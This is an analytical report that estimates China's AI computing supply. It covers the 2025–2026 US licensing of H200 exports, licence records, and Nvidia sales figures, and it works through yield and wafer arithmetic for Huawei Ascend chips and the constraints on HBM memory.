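The H200 calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20. According to AsiaOne, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. AMD could sell its equivalent, the MI325X. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

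Members of both parties objected. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025) describes a letter in which two senior Democrats demanded information about the decision and pointed to the chips' military uses. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked for the evidence behind the decision, according to Particle News. ArcaMax reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored a bill on chip export licences, which David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed as a limit on the president's powers.

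To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, an exporter has to meet several conditions, which BIS set out in detail:

- **Performance:** The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 passes easily, at 15,832 and 4,800. Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of more than 50,000 at 4-bit precision, does not.
- **American supply:** The exports must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
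- **Volume:** China's share of each product must stay below a cap tied to American sales.
- **Customers:** The buyer must not be a military user, must screen anyone to whom it rents the chips, and must describe its physical security. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and several other countries.
- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check the specifications of every shipment in the United States, though it may test a sample rather than every chip.

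The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still refuses sales to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere by default.

The testing condition also gave the government a way to collect its 25% payment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so to meet the condition Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. The government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports.

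### How the volume cap works

For each chip model, the exporter adds up the TPP of all units American customers have received since the model went on sale. Exports to China may total no more than half that sum. Every unit of a model has the same TPP, so in practice the cap is half the number of chips American customers have received. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by a data-centre vendor, puts the cap at up to 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, which would mean that American customers had received about 1.8 million.

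Introl describes 900,000 chips as twice China's domestic production capacity for 2026. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei alone will produce 880,000 H100e that year, which is about equal to 900,000 H200s, since an H200 counts as one H100e. The cap would let China buy in one go almost twice as much computing power as ChinaTalk counts from all earlier legal purchases.

The cap also ends the practice of designing chips for China, at least under this policy, because a chip that Nvidia never sold in the United States would have a cap of zero. As a result, estimators can no longer count every unit sold as a Chinese purchase, as they could with the H20. For the H200 they need a separate figure for China from either Nvidia or the licensing authority, and in November 2026 they got figures from both.

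### What the licence records show

The US government normally keeps licence applications secret. Kessler told Congress in July that the Commerce Department had given it a confidential list of the H200 applications, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. On 19 November, Mast used his powers as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to publish the records. The documents are attached to the committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

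Companies applied to export 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists Tencent as the largest named buyer, with 150,000 chips, followed by Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000. The total would be about 880,000 H100e if every approved chip was an H200, or about 1.16 million if every one was an MI325X, which is about a third faster.

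The 3.4 million chips in the applications are the closest thing to a public count of orders, but they probably overstate demand. A buyer that expects a refusal or a partial approval has reason to ask for more than it needs. The same order could also appear twice if two suppliers applied to fill it. The committee also says some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling, so some of the chips requested may not have been real orders from the named customers.

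The approvals have also been confused with shipments. Chris McGuire, a former US official, complained to Reuters that over 30% of "the AI chips sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The four companies named above do hold 31% of the approvals, but the records do not show that any of those chips were sent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

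Accounts differ on how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. The Commerce Department says the January rule added significant security requirements, and Nvidia says the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Deliveries matter more for the count than the quality of the review. BIS had approved nearly 900,000 chips by the end of May, but hardly any had arrived.

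### Why Beijing held the chips back

The Chinese government had already discouraged purchases of the H20. In July 2025 Nvidia applied to resume sales of the chip and said US officials had assured it of licences, Wccftech reported. Within weeks China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

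The usual explanation for China's limits on H200 purchases is self-reliance. China signalled in January that it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances", according to investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026). Sacks had said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chip because it wanted semiconductor independence, Particle News reported. Reuters' sources also describe a reluctance to depend more on American technology. If Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they wanted, they would buy fewer chips from Huawei and its domestic rivals, which Beijing also supports with subsidies and purchasing rules.

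Chinese technology companies still want the H200, because demand for their AI services is growing faster than their supply of chips. In August, Beijing responded by issuing import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company was understood to have Washington's permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. With about ten approved companies, the total would be at most about a million chips, roughly the same as the committee's total. Tencent's 150,000 is above the limit James reported, but that figure includes its subsidiaries.

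The two governments' rules left the companies very little choice of where to put the chips. Beijing wanted most of them outside the mainland, while Washington's policy favoured only users in China and Macau. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a company could keep its H200s there without breaking either set of rules. But it could not easily run them there, because Hong Kong does not have the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

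About that many chips had piled up in Hong Kong by early November, awaiting shipment to the mainland while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter.

### From approval to delivery

Reports of the first deliveries differ because they refer to different events. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten companies but that Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July, Kessler testified that shipments had begun but were "very few". In August, Tom's Hardware reported that the first H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent. A chip that left the United States in July could have sat in Hong Kong until August, so Kessler and Tom's Hardware may both be right. By November, several major internet companies had each obtained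 about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' sources.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2% of Nvidia's reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

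### Turning $2.4 billion into chips

Dividing the revenue figure by an assumed price gives an estimate of the number of chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) reports that a Chinese university bought two H200s in October for 437,350 yuan each. That is about $62,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. This was a retail price during a severe shortage, when quotes for eight-H200 servers had roughly tripled in a year. Nvidia presumably received much less per chip from customers that buy thousands at a time. A reasonable assumption is $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, with the upper end allowing for buyers who paid some or all of the 25% tariff on top of the usual price.

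- At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 chips.
- At $30,000, it buys 80,000.
- At $40,000, it buys 60,000.

The range is the same in H100e. Even at the university's price, the money would have bought about 39,000 chips.

The range assumes that all $2.4 billion went on H200s. Kress's phrase, "licensed Hopper data centre products", could also cover networking equipment or complete servers, in which case Nvidia sold fewer chips. It could cover H20s as well. At an assumed $12,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 200,000 H20s, which would add only 30,000 H100e. That would be more than twice as many chips as in the main range, but at most half the computing power.

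The estimate fits the reports of deliveries fairly well. If "several" companies means four to seven, they received 40,000 to 70,000 H200s on the mainland, and the rest of the chips Nvidia sold could be in Hong Kong.

The $2.4 billion figure does not fit the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips. It implies a price of $4,000 per chip, which is far below any plausible price. At $30,000 each, the chips would have brought in $18 billion, about a sixth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. Earlier sales cannot explain much of the gap, since Kessler described shipments as very few in July. A company normally records revenue only when control of the goods passes to the customer, so the gap may exist because Nvidia or a distributor still owned most of the chips. An estimator could test this by looking for an unusual rise in Nvidia's inventories. The sources may also have given Reuters too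 high a number.

### Licences, orders and deliveries are separate counts

The H200 episode has produced at least five figures for what sounds like the same thing, and the largest is more than 35 times the smallest:

| What the figure counts | Chips | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | 3.4 million, Nvidia and AMD | December 2025–May 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
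| Licences approved | 879,868, Nvidia and AMD | December 2025–May 2026 | Inquisitr |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Early November 2026 | AsiaOne |
| Chips sold | 60,000–96,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Calculated from Nvidia's $2.4 billion |
| Chips obtained by internet companies | About 10,000 each for several firms | By November 2026 | AsiaOne |

Chips add to China's computing power only once they reach a data centre that can run them. A licence permits a sale but does not oblige anyone to buy, and an order can wait indefinitely for a licence from the US or Chinese government. ChinaTalk was therefore right to leave pending H200 and MI325X orders out of its total. Including the approvals that followed would have roughly tripled its estimate of legal purchases, even though most of those chips never arrived.

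ChinaTalk's figure of 463,000 plus the H200s that Nvidia has now sold brings legal purchases to between 520,000 and 560,000 H100e. Without chips in Hong Kong, the total would be between 500,000 and 530,000. Neither range includes the MI325X, because AMD gave no numbers in its public response to the committee.

The stockpile could quickly raise the total. If it is as large as Reuters' sources say, its release would bring legal purchases to more than a million H100e, above ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 for all the chips China had made itself. Nvidia's halt stops new shipments, but the chips in Hong Kong have already left the United States and need only Beijing's approval.

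## Counting the logic dies China can make

Nvidia publishes its revenue, but Chinese factories do not publish how many AI dies they make. An estimator has to start from factory capacity instead, and most of China's advanced capacity belongs to SMIC. The calculation is:

good dies a year = wafers a month × 12 × share used for AI chips × dies per wafer × yield

A wafer is a disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across, on which a factory prints many identical dies before cutting them apart.

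### A worked example for 2026

In his estimate for 2026, the researcher Erich Grunewald assumes that SMIC processes about 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm-class and denser nodes. He assumes that Huawei gets 75% of them and uses half of its share for AI chips, since it also needs wafers for its phones. Each die in the estimate measures 666 square millimetres, about the size of those in the Ascend 910C.

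1. At 60,000 a month, SMIC processes 720,000 wafers a year.
2. Huawei gets 540,000 of them and uses 270,000 for AI chips.
3. A wafer has an area of 70,686 square millimetres, enough for 106 dies if they could fill it completely. Rectangular dies leave gaps around a round edge. A common approximation for the loss is π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × die area), which comes to 26 dies and leaves 80.
4. The 270,000 wafers therefore hold 21.6 million dies, including faulty ones.
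5. Published reports put the yield at 35%, 40% or 65%, which gives 7.6 million, 8.6 million or 14 million good dies.

The middle yield gives Grunewald's result of roughly 9 million dies. Each percentage point of yield changes the total by 216,000 dies, enough for 108,000 910Cs. The reported yields may also measure different things, because a chipmaker can count only perfect dies or include those that work with a few faulty cores switched off.

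Each 910C uses two dies, so 8.6 million dies would make 4.3 million 910Cs, or about 3.3 million H100 equivalents. That is almost four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, because Huawei will run short of memory before it runs short of logic dies.

### How many wafers, and for whom

The number of wafers is even less certain than the yield. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, which matches Grunewald's figure, and 80,000 in 2027. It calls these forecasts conservative. Sources in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* put national output much lower, at less than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years.

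Some of the gap may come from comparing the machines' capacity with their actual output, or from different definitions of "advanced". With 20,000 wafers a month and Grunewald's other assumptions, Huawei would get 2.9 million dies at a 40% yield. If SMIC rose steadily from 45,000 wafers a month and reached 60,000 only at the end of 2026, it would average 52,500 for the year, and the total would fall from 8.6 million dies to 7.6 million.

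Huawei's share could also shrink. Central and local governments help decide which designers get manufacturing capacity, and they favour Huawei, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, according to Nikkei Asia's sources. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and was raising prices. That figure includes SMIC's older nodes, so its advanced lines may be more or less busy.

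Other factories may add to the total. SMIC is licensing its two newest 7 nm-class processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, at the government's direction. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* expects only several thousand wafers a month there by the end of 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that these could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. Nikkei Asia's sources say those factories are still preparing for production, so it would be premature to add capacity equal to SMIC's to the count.

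Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but at 80 dies per wafer they would provide only 1.6 million, even if every die worked. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* restates the figure as several million chips a year. That is consistent with a 40% yield, at which the wafers would provide 7.7 million working dies a year, enough for 3.8 million two-die 910Cs.

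### Why large dies fail more often

Defects such as dust particles and malformed wires fall on a wafer more or less at random. A large die covers more area and is therefore more likely to catch one. If D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area, the chance that a die has none is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Epoch AI uses the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the process leaves about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies made with it would work. For a 666-square-millimetre die, the yield would be 18%, half the lowest reported yield. Either SMIC's process has fewer defects than Epoch AI's example assumes, or the reported yields count partly faulty dies as working.

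The same formula shows why Huawei shrank its dies to about 400 square millimetres for the 950. The table shows what the yield of the smaller die would be at the defect density implied by a given yield for the larger one.

| Yield at 666 mm² | Good dies per wafer | Yield at 400 mm² | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 14 | 35% | 50 |
| 35% | 28 | 53% | 76 |
| 40% | 32 | 58% | 82 |
| 65% | 52 | 77% | 110 |

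Huawei gets more computing power from a wafer by making the 950's smaller dies, even though each is less powerful than a 910C die. At the 40% starting yield, a wafer provides 41 pairs of dies for the 950 (21 H100e), compared with 16 pairs for the 910C (12 H100e). The advantage is largest when yields are poor. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise treats smaller dies joined by advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields and large volumes.

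The 950 uses a newer process than the 910C, so its defect density may be higher than the figure assumed in the table. An estimate of working dies that applies the 910C's yield to the 950 could easily be too high.

### Making 7 nm-class chips without EUV

A factory prints a chip's pattern by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. TSMC makes its densest chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has no EUV machines and uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. One DUV exposure can print parallel lines about 80 nanometres apart, centre to centre. The closest wires in SMIC's N+3 process, which Huawei uses for the 950, are 32.5 nanometres apart.

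SMIC reduces the spacing between lines by multiplying them after printing. It covers the printed lines with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' sides. It then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow walls in place of each one and halving the spacing. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to a quarter of the original.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) inferred these steps from cross-sections of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. They think SMIC prints a grid at 128 nanometres and divides it by four to make the fins of its transistors. SMIC also appears to use the fourfold method for the most closely spaced wires and the twofold method for the next two layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres. The process fits 113.4 million transistors into each square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of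 TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV.

To reach this density, SMIC has to deposit and etch more films and use further exposures to cut the lines into separate wires. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, each scanner can finish only a third as many wafers of that layer in a day. Each new pattern also has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, so every added step adds to the risk of ruining a die. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 does not match N6 on cost or maturity. A source told Nikkei Asia that the quality and quantity of SMIC's output remain the main bottleneck.

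The Kirin 9030's high density does not make it highly efficient, either. Apple's low-power processor core is 20% faster on integer calculations than the Kirin's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the difference partly to Huawei's designs and partly to the older process.

### The dies Huawei got from TSMC

SMIC's early output was too small for Huawei's plans, so Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of the export controls. It bought them through a front company, Sophgo, for roughly $500 million, according to Epoch AI. That price is consistent with the number of dies. Assuming $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, which have room for 4 million dies. If 2.9 million of those were good, the yield would be about 72%, which is plausible for TSMC's mature 7 nm process.

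Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one die each. For 2025 they forecast 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, which have two. Those shipments would require about 2 million dies over the two years, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed, and the TSMC dies alone could have covered either total.

Huawei also used dies from SMIC, so it is hard to say when its stock of TSMC dies will run out. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the remainder during 2026. Either way, the 2024 and 2025 shipments are poor evidence of what Chinese factories could make, and a forecast that extends their trend would include dies that TSMC no longer supplies.

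Huawei may still get non-AI chips from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that in 2025 it was using shell companies to order network switch chips and server processors there. Each such order would free capacity at SMIC to make Ascend AI chips.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips does not cover some chips meant for uses other than data centres, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. A front company therefore had good reason to misdescribe its order. Under its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, BIS now presumes that an advanced logic die is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise.

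A manufacturer can overcome the presumption in three ways, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated in a final rule that April:

- **Approved designer:** BIS has vetted the company that designed the chip. A government committee looks at its compliance record, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent misuse, according to Wilson Sonsini.
- **Authorised designer:** The company meets certain criteria while it awaits approval. BIS has extended this temporary route from April to the end of December 2026.
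- **Approved packaging company:** A packaging firm that BIS has vetted finishes the chip and confirms that it meets the rule's limits.

Factories must also check and report on their dealings with authorised designers. BIS added 16 companies to its trade blacklist at the same time (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, 2025).

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether parts of the foundry rule still applied. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS that factories might now be able to send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He urged BIS to confirm that the checks were still in force.

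The November 2026 rule gave manufacturers fewer ways to overcome the presumption for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, Morrison Foerster explains. The remaining ways depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Checking the parent's location makes it harder for a Chinese company to order through a foreign subsidiary. A front company with a concealed owner could still get chips made if the factory failed to discover who controlled it.

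### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Without dies bought from TSMC, China has to rely on its own factories, whose growth depends heavily on imported machines. US controls cover American tools and some foreign-made ones, which BIS addressed in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). But Patel and colleagues write that the US routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies, on the grounds that their governments have their own controls.

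The table combines their account of lithography with Epoch AI's list of tools for joining and stacking dies.

| Equipment | Main suppliers | Access for China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | Barred |
| NXT:1980 DUV scanners | ASML | Allowed in 2025, including at some SMIC sites |
| Tools that deposit metal for vertical connections | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Controlled |
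| Tools that etch holes for those connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's controlled, Tokyo Electron's not |
| Wafer and die bonders | EV Group, Besi, Applied Materials | Not controlled |
| Inspection tools for bonded dies | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | Not controlled |

The NXT:1980 matters most for the die count. Patel and colleagues judge it fully capable of making 7 nm-class logic, and probably denser chips if the buyer accepts low throughput and yield. Controls also depend partly on whether a factory makes advanced chips. According to a Nikkei Asia source, SMIC does not describe any of its sites as advanced, which may make it harder for suppliers and regulators to know where a machine will be used.

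Washington usually signals new controls well in advance, and Japan and the Netherlands often match them six months later, or never. Chinese chipmakers use the time to stockpile years' worth of machines. Many of the important Japanese suppliers get well over 40% of their revenue from China. Patel and colleagues also point out that the Dutch and Japanese rules lack matching controls on re-exports, so a machine can reach China through a third country. Huawei, which bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024 and became the world's fourth-largest buyer.

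Congress is close to acting on these gaps. On 8 December 2026, the House and Senate put identical text from the MATCH Act into their drafts of the annual defence bill. Allies would have 150 days to match US controls on advanced equipment, after which Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' tools (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). Companies would need a licence to service machines at Chinese-owned chip factories in China. The rules would expire after five years.

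The next day, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington to lobby against the bill, which he had told his parliament went "way too far". ASML warned Dutch lawmakers that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. The company has a large commercial stake, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

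If the bill passes in this form, the 150 days would give Chinese factories another chance to stockpile machines. The servicing requirement could do more to limit output, because it would also apply to machines that China already owns. Scanners need spare parts and regular maintenance, and SMIC has an unusually strong need to keep them precisely aligned because it uses repeated patterning.

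## Counting memory and finished Chinese chips

An Ascend 910C contains two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, so the number Huawei can finish is:

910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Packaging yield is the share of chips that work after a packaging company has mounted the dies and memory on the interposer. A failed package usually wastes the working dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 80%.

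On Grunewald's assumptions, Huawei gets about 8.6 million logic dies in 2026, enough for 4.3 million chips. The memory allows far fewer:

- With 7 million stacks, Huawei has memory for 875,000 chips, of which 700,000 work.
- With 2 million stacks, it has memory for 250,000 chips, of which 200,000 work.

Extra logic dies would not increase the number of finished chips in either case, because Huawei would need more than 34 million memory stacks before logic dies became the limit. Both stack counts come from Patel and colleagues, who reported that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 and who expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026.

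Published estimates of how many chips can be made from the same number of stacks often differ. Patel and colleagues write that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes eight stacks per chip and no packaging losses. At a yield of 80%, the stacks would make 1.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that the same stockpile is enough for roughly 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, which would make about 1 million 910Cs or 2 million of the older 910Bs, which have four stacks each. For 2 million stacks, Patel and colleagues give 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Even with no packaging losses, 2 million stacks can make only 250,000 chips, and 300,000 would need 2.4 million stacks, so they may have rounded the number of stacks down.

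Memory stacks also differ in capacity. Those in the stockpile hold 16 gigabytes each, while the Ascend 950DT has four stacks of 24 gigabytes, or 96 in total, so an estimate that covers several chips is safer in gigabytes than in stacks.

### Why HBM is hard to make

To make HBM, a factory starts with wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The DRAM dies for HBM3, the generation that CXMT has been trying to master, are three or four times as large as standard ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. As with large logic dies, fewer fit on a wafer and a larger share fail. The factory etches holes through the dies and fills them with copper to carry signals up and down the stack. It then grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts it up and bonds eight or twelve dies into a stack. Dies this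 thin crack and warp easily, and a single bad layer can ruin the stack.

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work when they come off the wafer and that 70% of its eight-die stacks survive assembly. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25%. Taller stacks have lower yields because losses compound with each layer. For 70% of eight-die stacks to survive, each layer has to succeed about 95.6% of the time (0.956^8 ≈ 0.70). At the same rate per layer, only 58% of twelve-die stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to 20%.

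CXMT also has little commercial reason to make HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as one of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM extremely profitable, with CXMT's operating margin reaching about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues point out that the prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing does not mention HBM. They expect CXMT to move more wafers to HBM mainly because the government wants it to.

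### The December 2024 controls and the stockpile

BIS announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Two SemiAnalysis articles disagree about which generations of HBM the controls cover. Patel and colleagues write that the controls cover anything more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation, while Wang and colleagues include HBM2E itself. The second reading fits buyers' behaviour better. Chinese companies rushed to import stacks that were largely HBM2E, and they would have had no reason to hurry if HBM2E was going to stay legal.

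Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks in the stockpile, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western chip designers and sold its HBM to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. Although US officials and the press had discussed the restrictions for months before BIS acted, Samsung shipped more than half of its total in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline. At eight stacks per chip and a yield of 80%, the stacks shipped in those four weeks were enough for 700,000 910Cs, more than Patel and colleagues forecast for all of 2025.

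### HBM that arrived after the controls

The controls treat HBM differently depending on whether it is shipped alone or inside a finished product. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, exploited this by supplying China with non-functional chips with HBM mounted on them. Buyers could remove the memory and put it on Chinese chips. Patel and colleagues believe the trade stopped after they exposed it, because the two companies' revenue returned to normal.

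Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggled HBM on the same revenue figures, which both companies publish every month. It treats any revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled memory, divides it by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the result to Huawei. It concludes that the HBM smuggled in 2025 was enough for about 150,000 910Cs, and that the 2026 flow is enough for about 80,000 950DTs. Working backwards from those chip counts with the same packaging yield gives sales of roughly $450 million for 2025 and $180 million for 2026.

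Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. A distributor's revenue can rise for lawful reasons, and other smugglers may not publish accounts. The estimate also assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, though some of that markup may go to middlemen. If the distributors charged $30 a gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to half as much memory, and Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 77,000 H100e lower, or 9%.

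Chinese companies still seem to have other ways to get HBM. Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that some were still getting HBM3 through foreign offices or partner firms in third countries. Packaging companies and middlemen also ship partly assembled modules that the rules do not treat as finished processors. But SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can now sell all the HBM they make outside China, so they have less reason to risk breaking the rules.

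### What CXMT and XMC can make

CXMT is already a large memory company. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* puts its capacity at about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. Wccftech's *China largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* relays a Korean press report that CXMT plans to use 60,000 a month for HBM.

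CXMT's accounts support the low figure for 2025. The company earned about 99% of its $8.6 billion in revenue from ordinary DRAM, which leaves at most about $86 million for HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, that would buy 5.7 million gigabytes, enough for about 36,000 910Cs.

The other Chinese producer, XMC of Wuhan, belongs to the flash-memory maker YMTC. Tom's Hardware reports that XMC bought equipment to package about 3,000 wafers of HBM a month. Epoch AI assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

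Even if CXMT were starting 30,000 memory wafers a month by December, this would have little effect on the number of chips Huawei finishes in 2026. CXMT reaches that rate only at the end of the year, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip, so wafers started after July become chips in 2027. These two adjustments reduce Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to 240,000 950DTs, from the almost one million that multiplying 30,000 by twelve would give.

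CXMT's next product is HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's H200 uses. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making it in small quantities. On 28 October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one of the two people expected limited production within two months. About 20% to 30% of the output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, and one of the sources expected it to cost more than foreign HBM3E.

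Companies do not normally start production at such a yield, but CXMT is going ahead because chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. The prices of finished chips point to the same shortage. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports a 60% rise for the 950DT.

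It is still unclear who makes the HBM in the 950DT. Huawei says it designed the memory itself but has disclosed little about its production. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Yet DeepSeek serves a model on 950DT chips. CXMT may be making more HBM than outsiders can see, or Huawei may be using more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumes. A teardown could settle the question, as one did for the 910C.

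### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and it reaches this figure by working out how many chips each source of memory can support. The calculation for the old stockpile runs as follows:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
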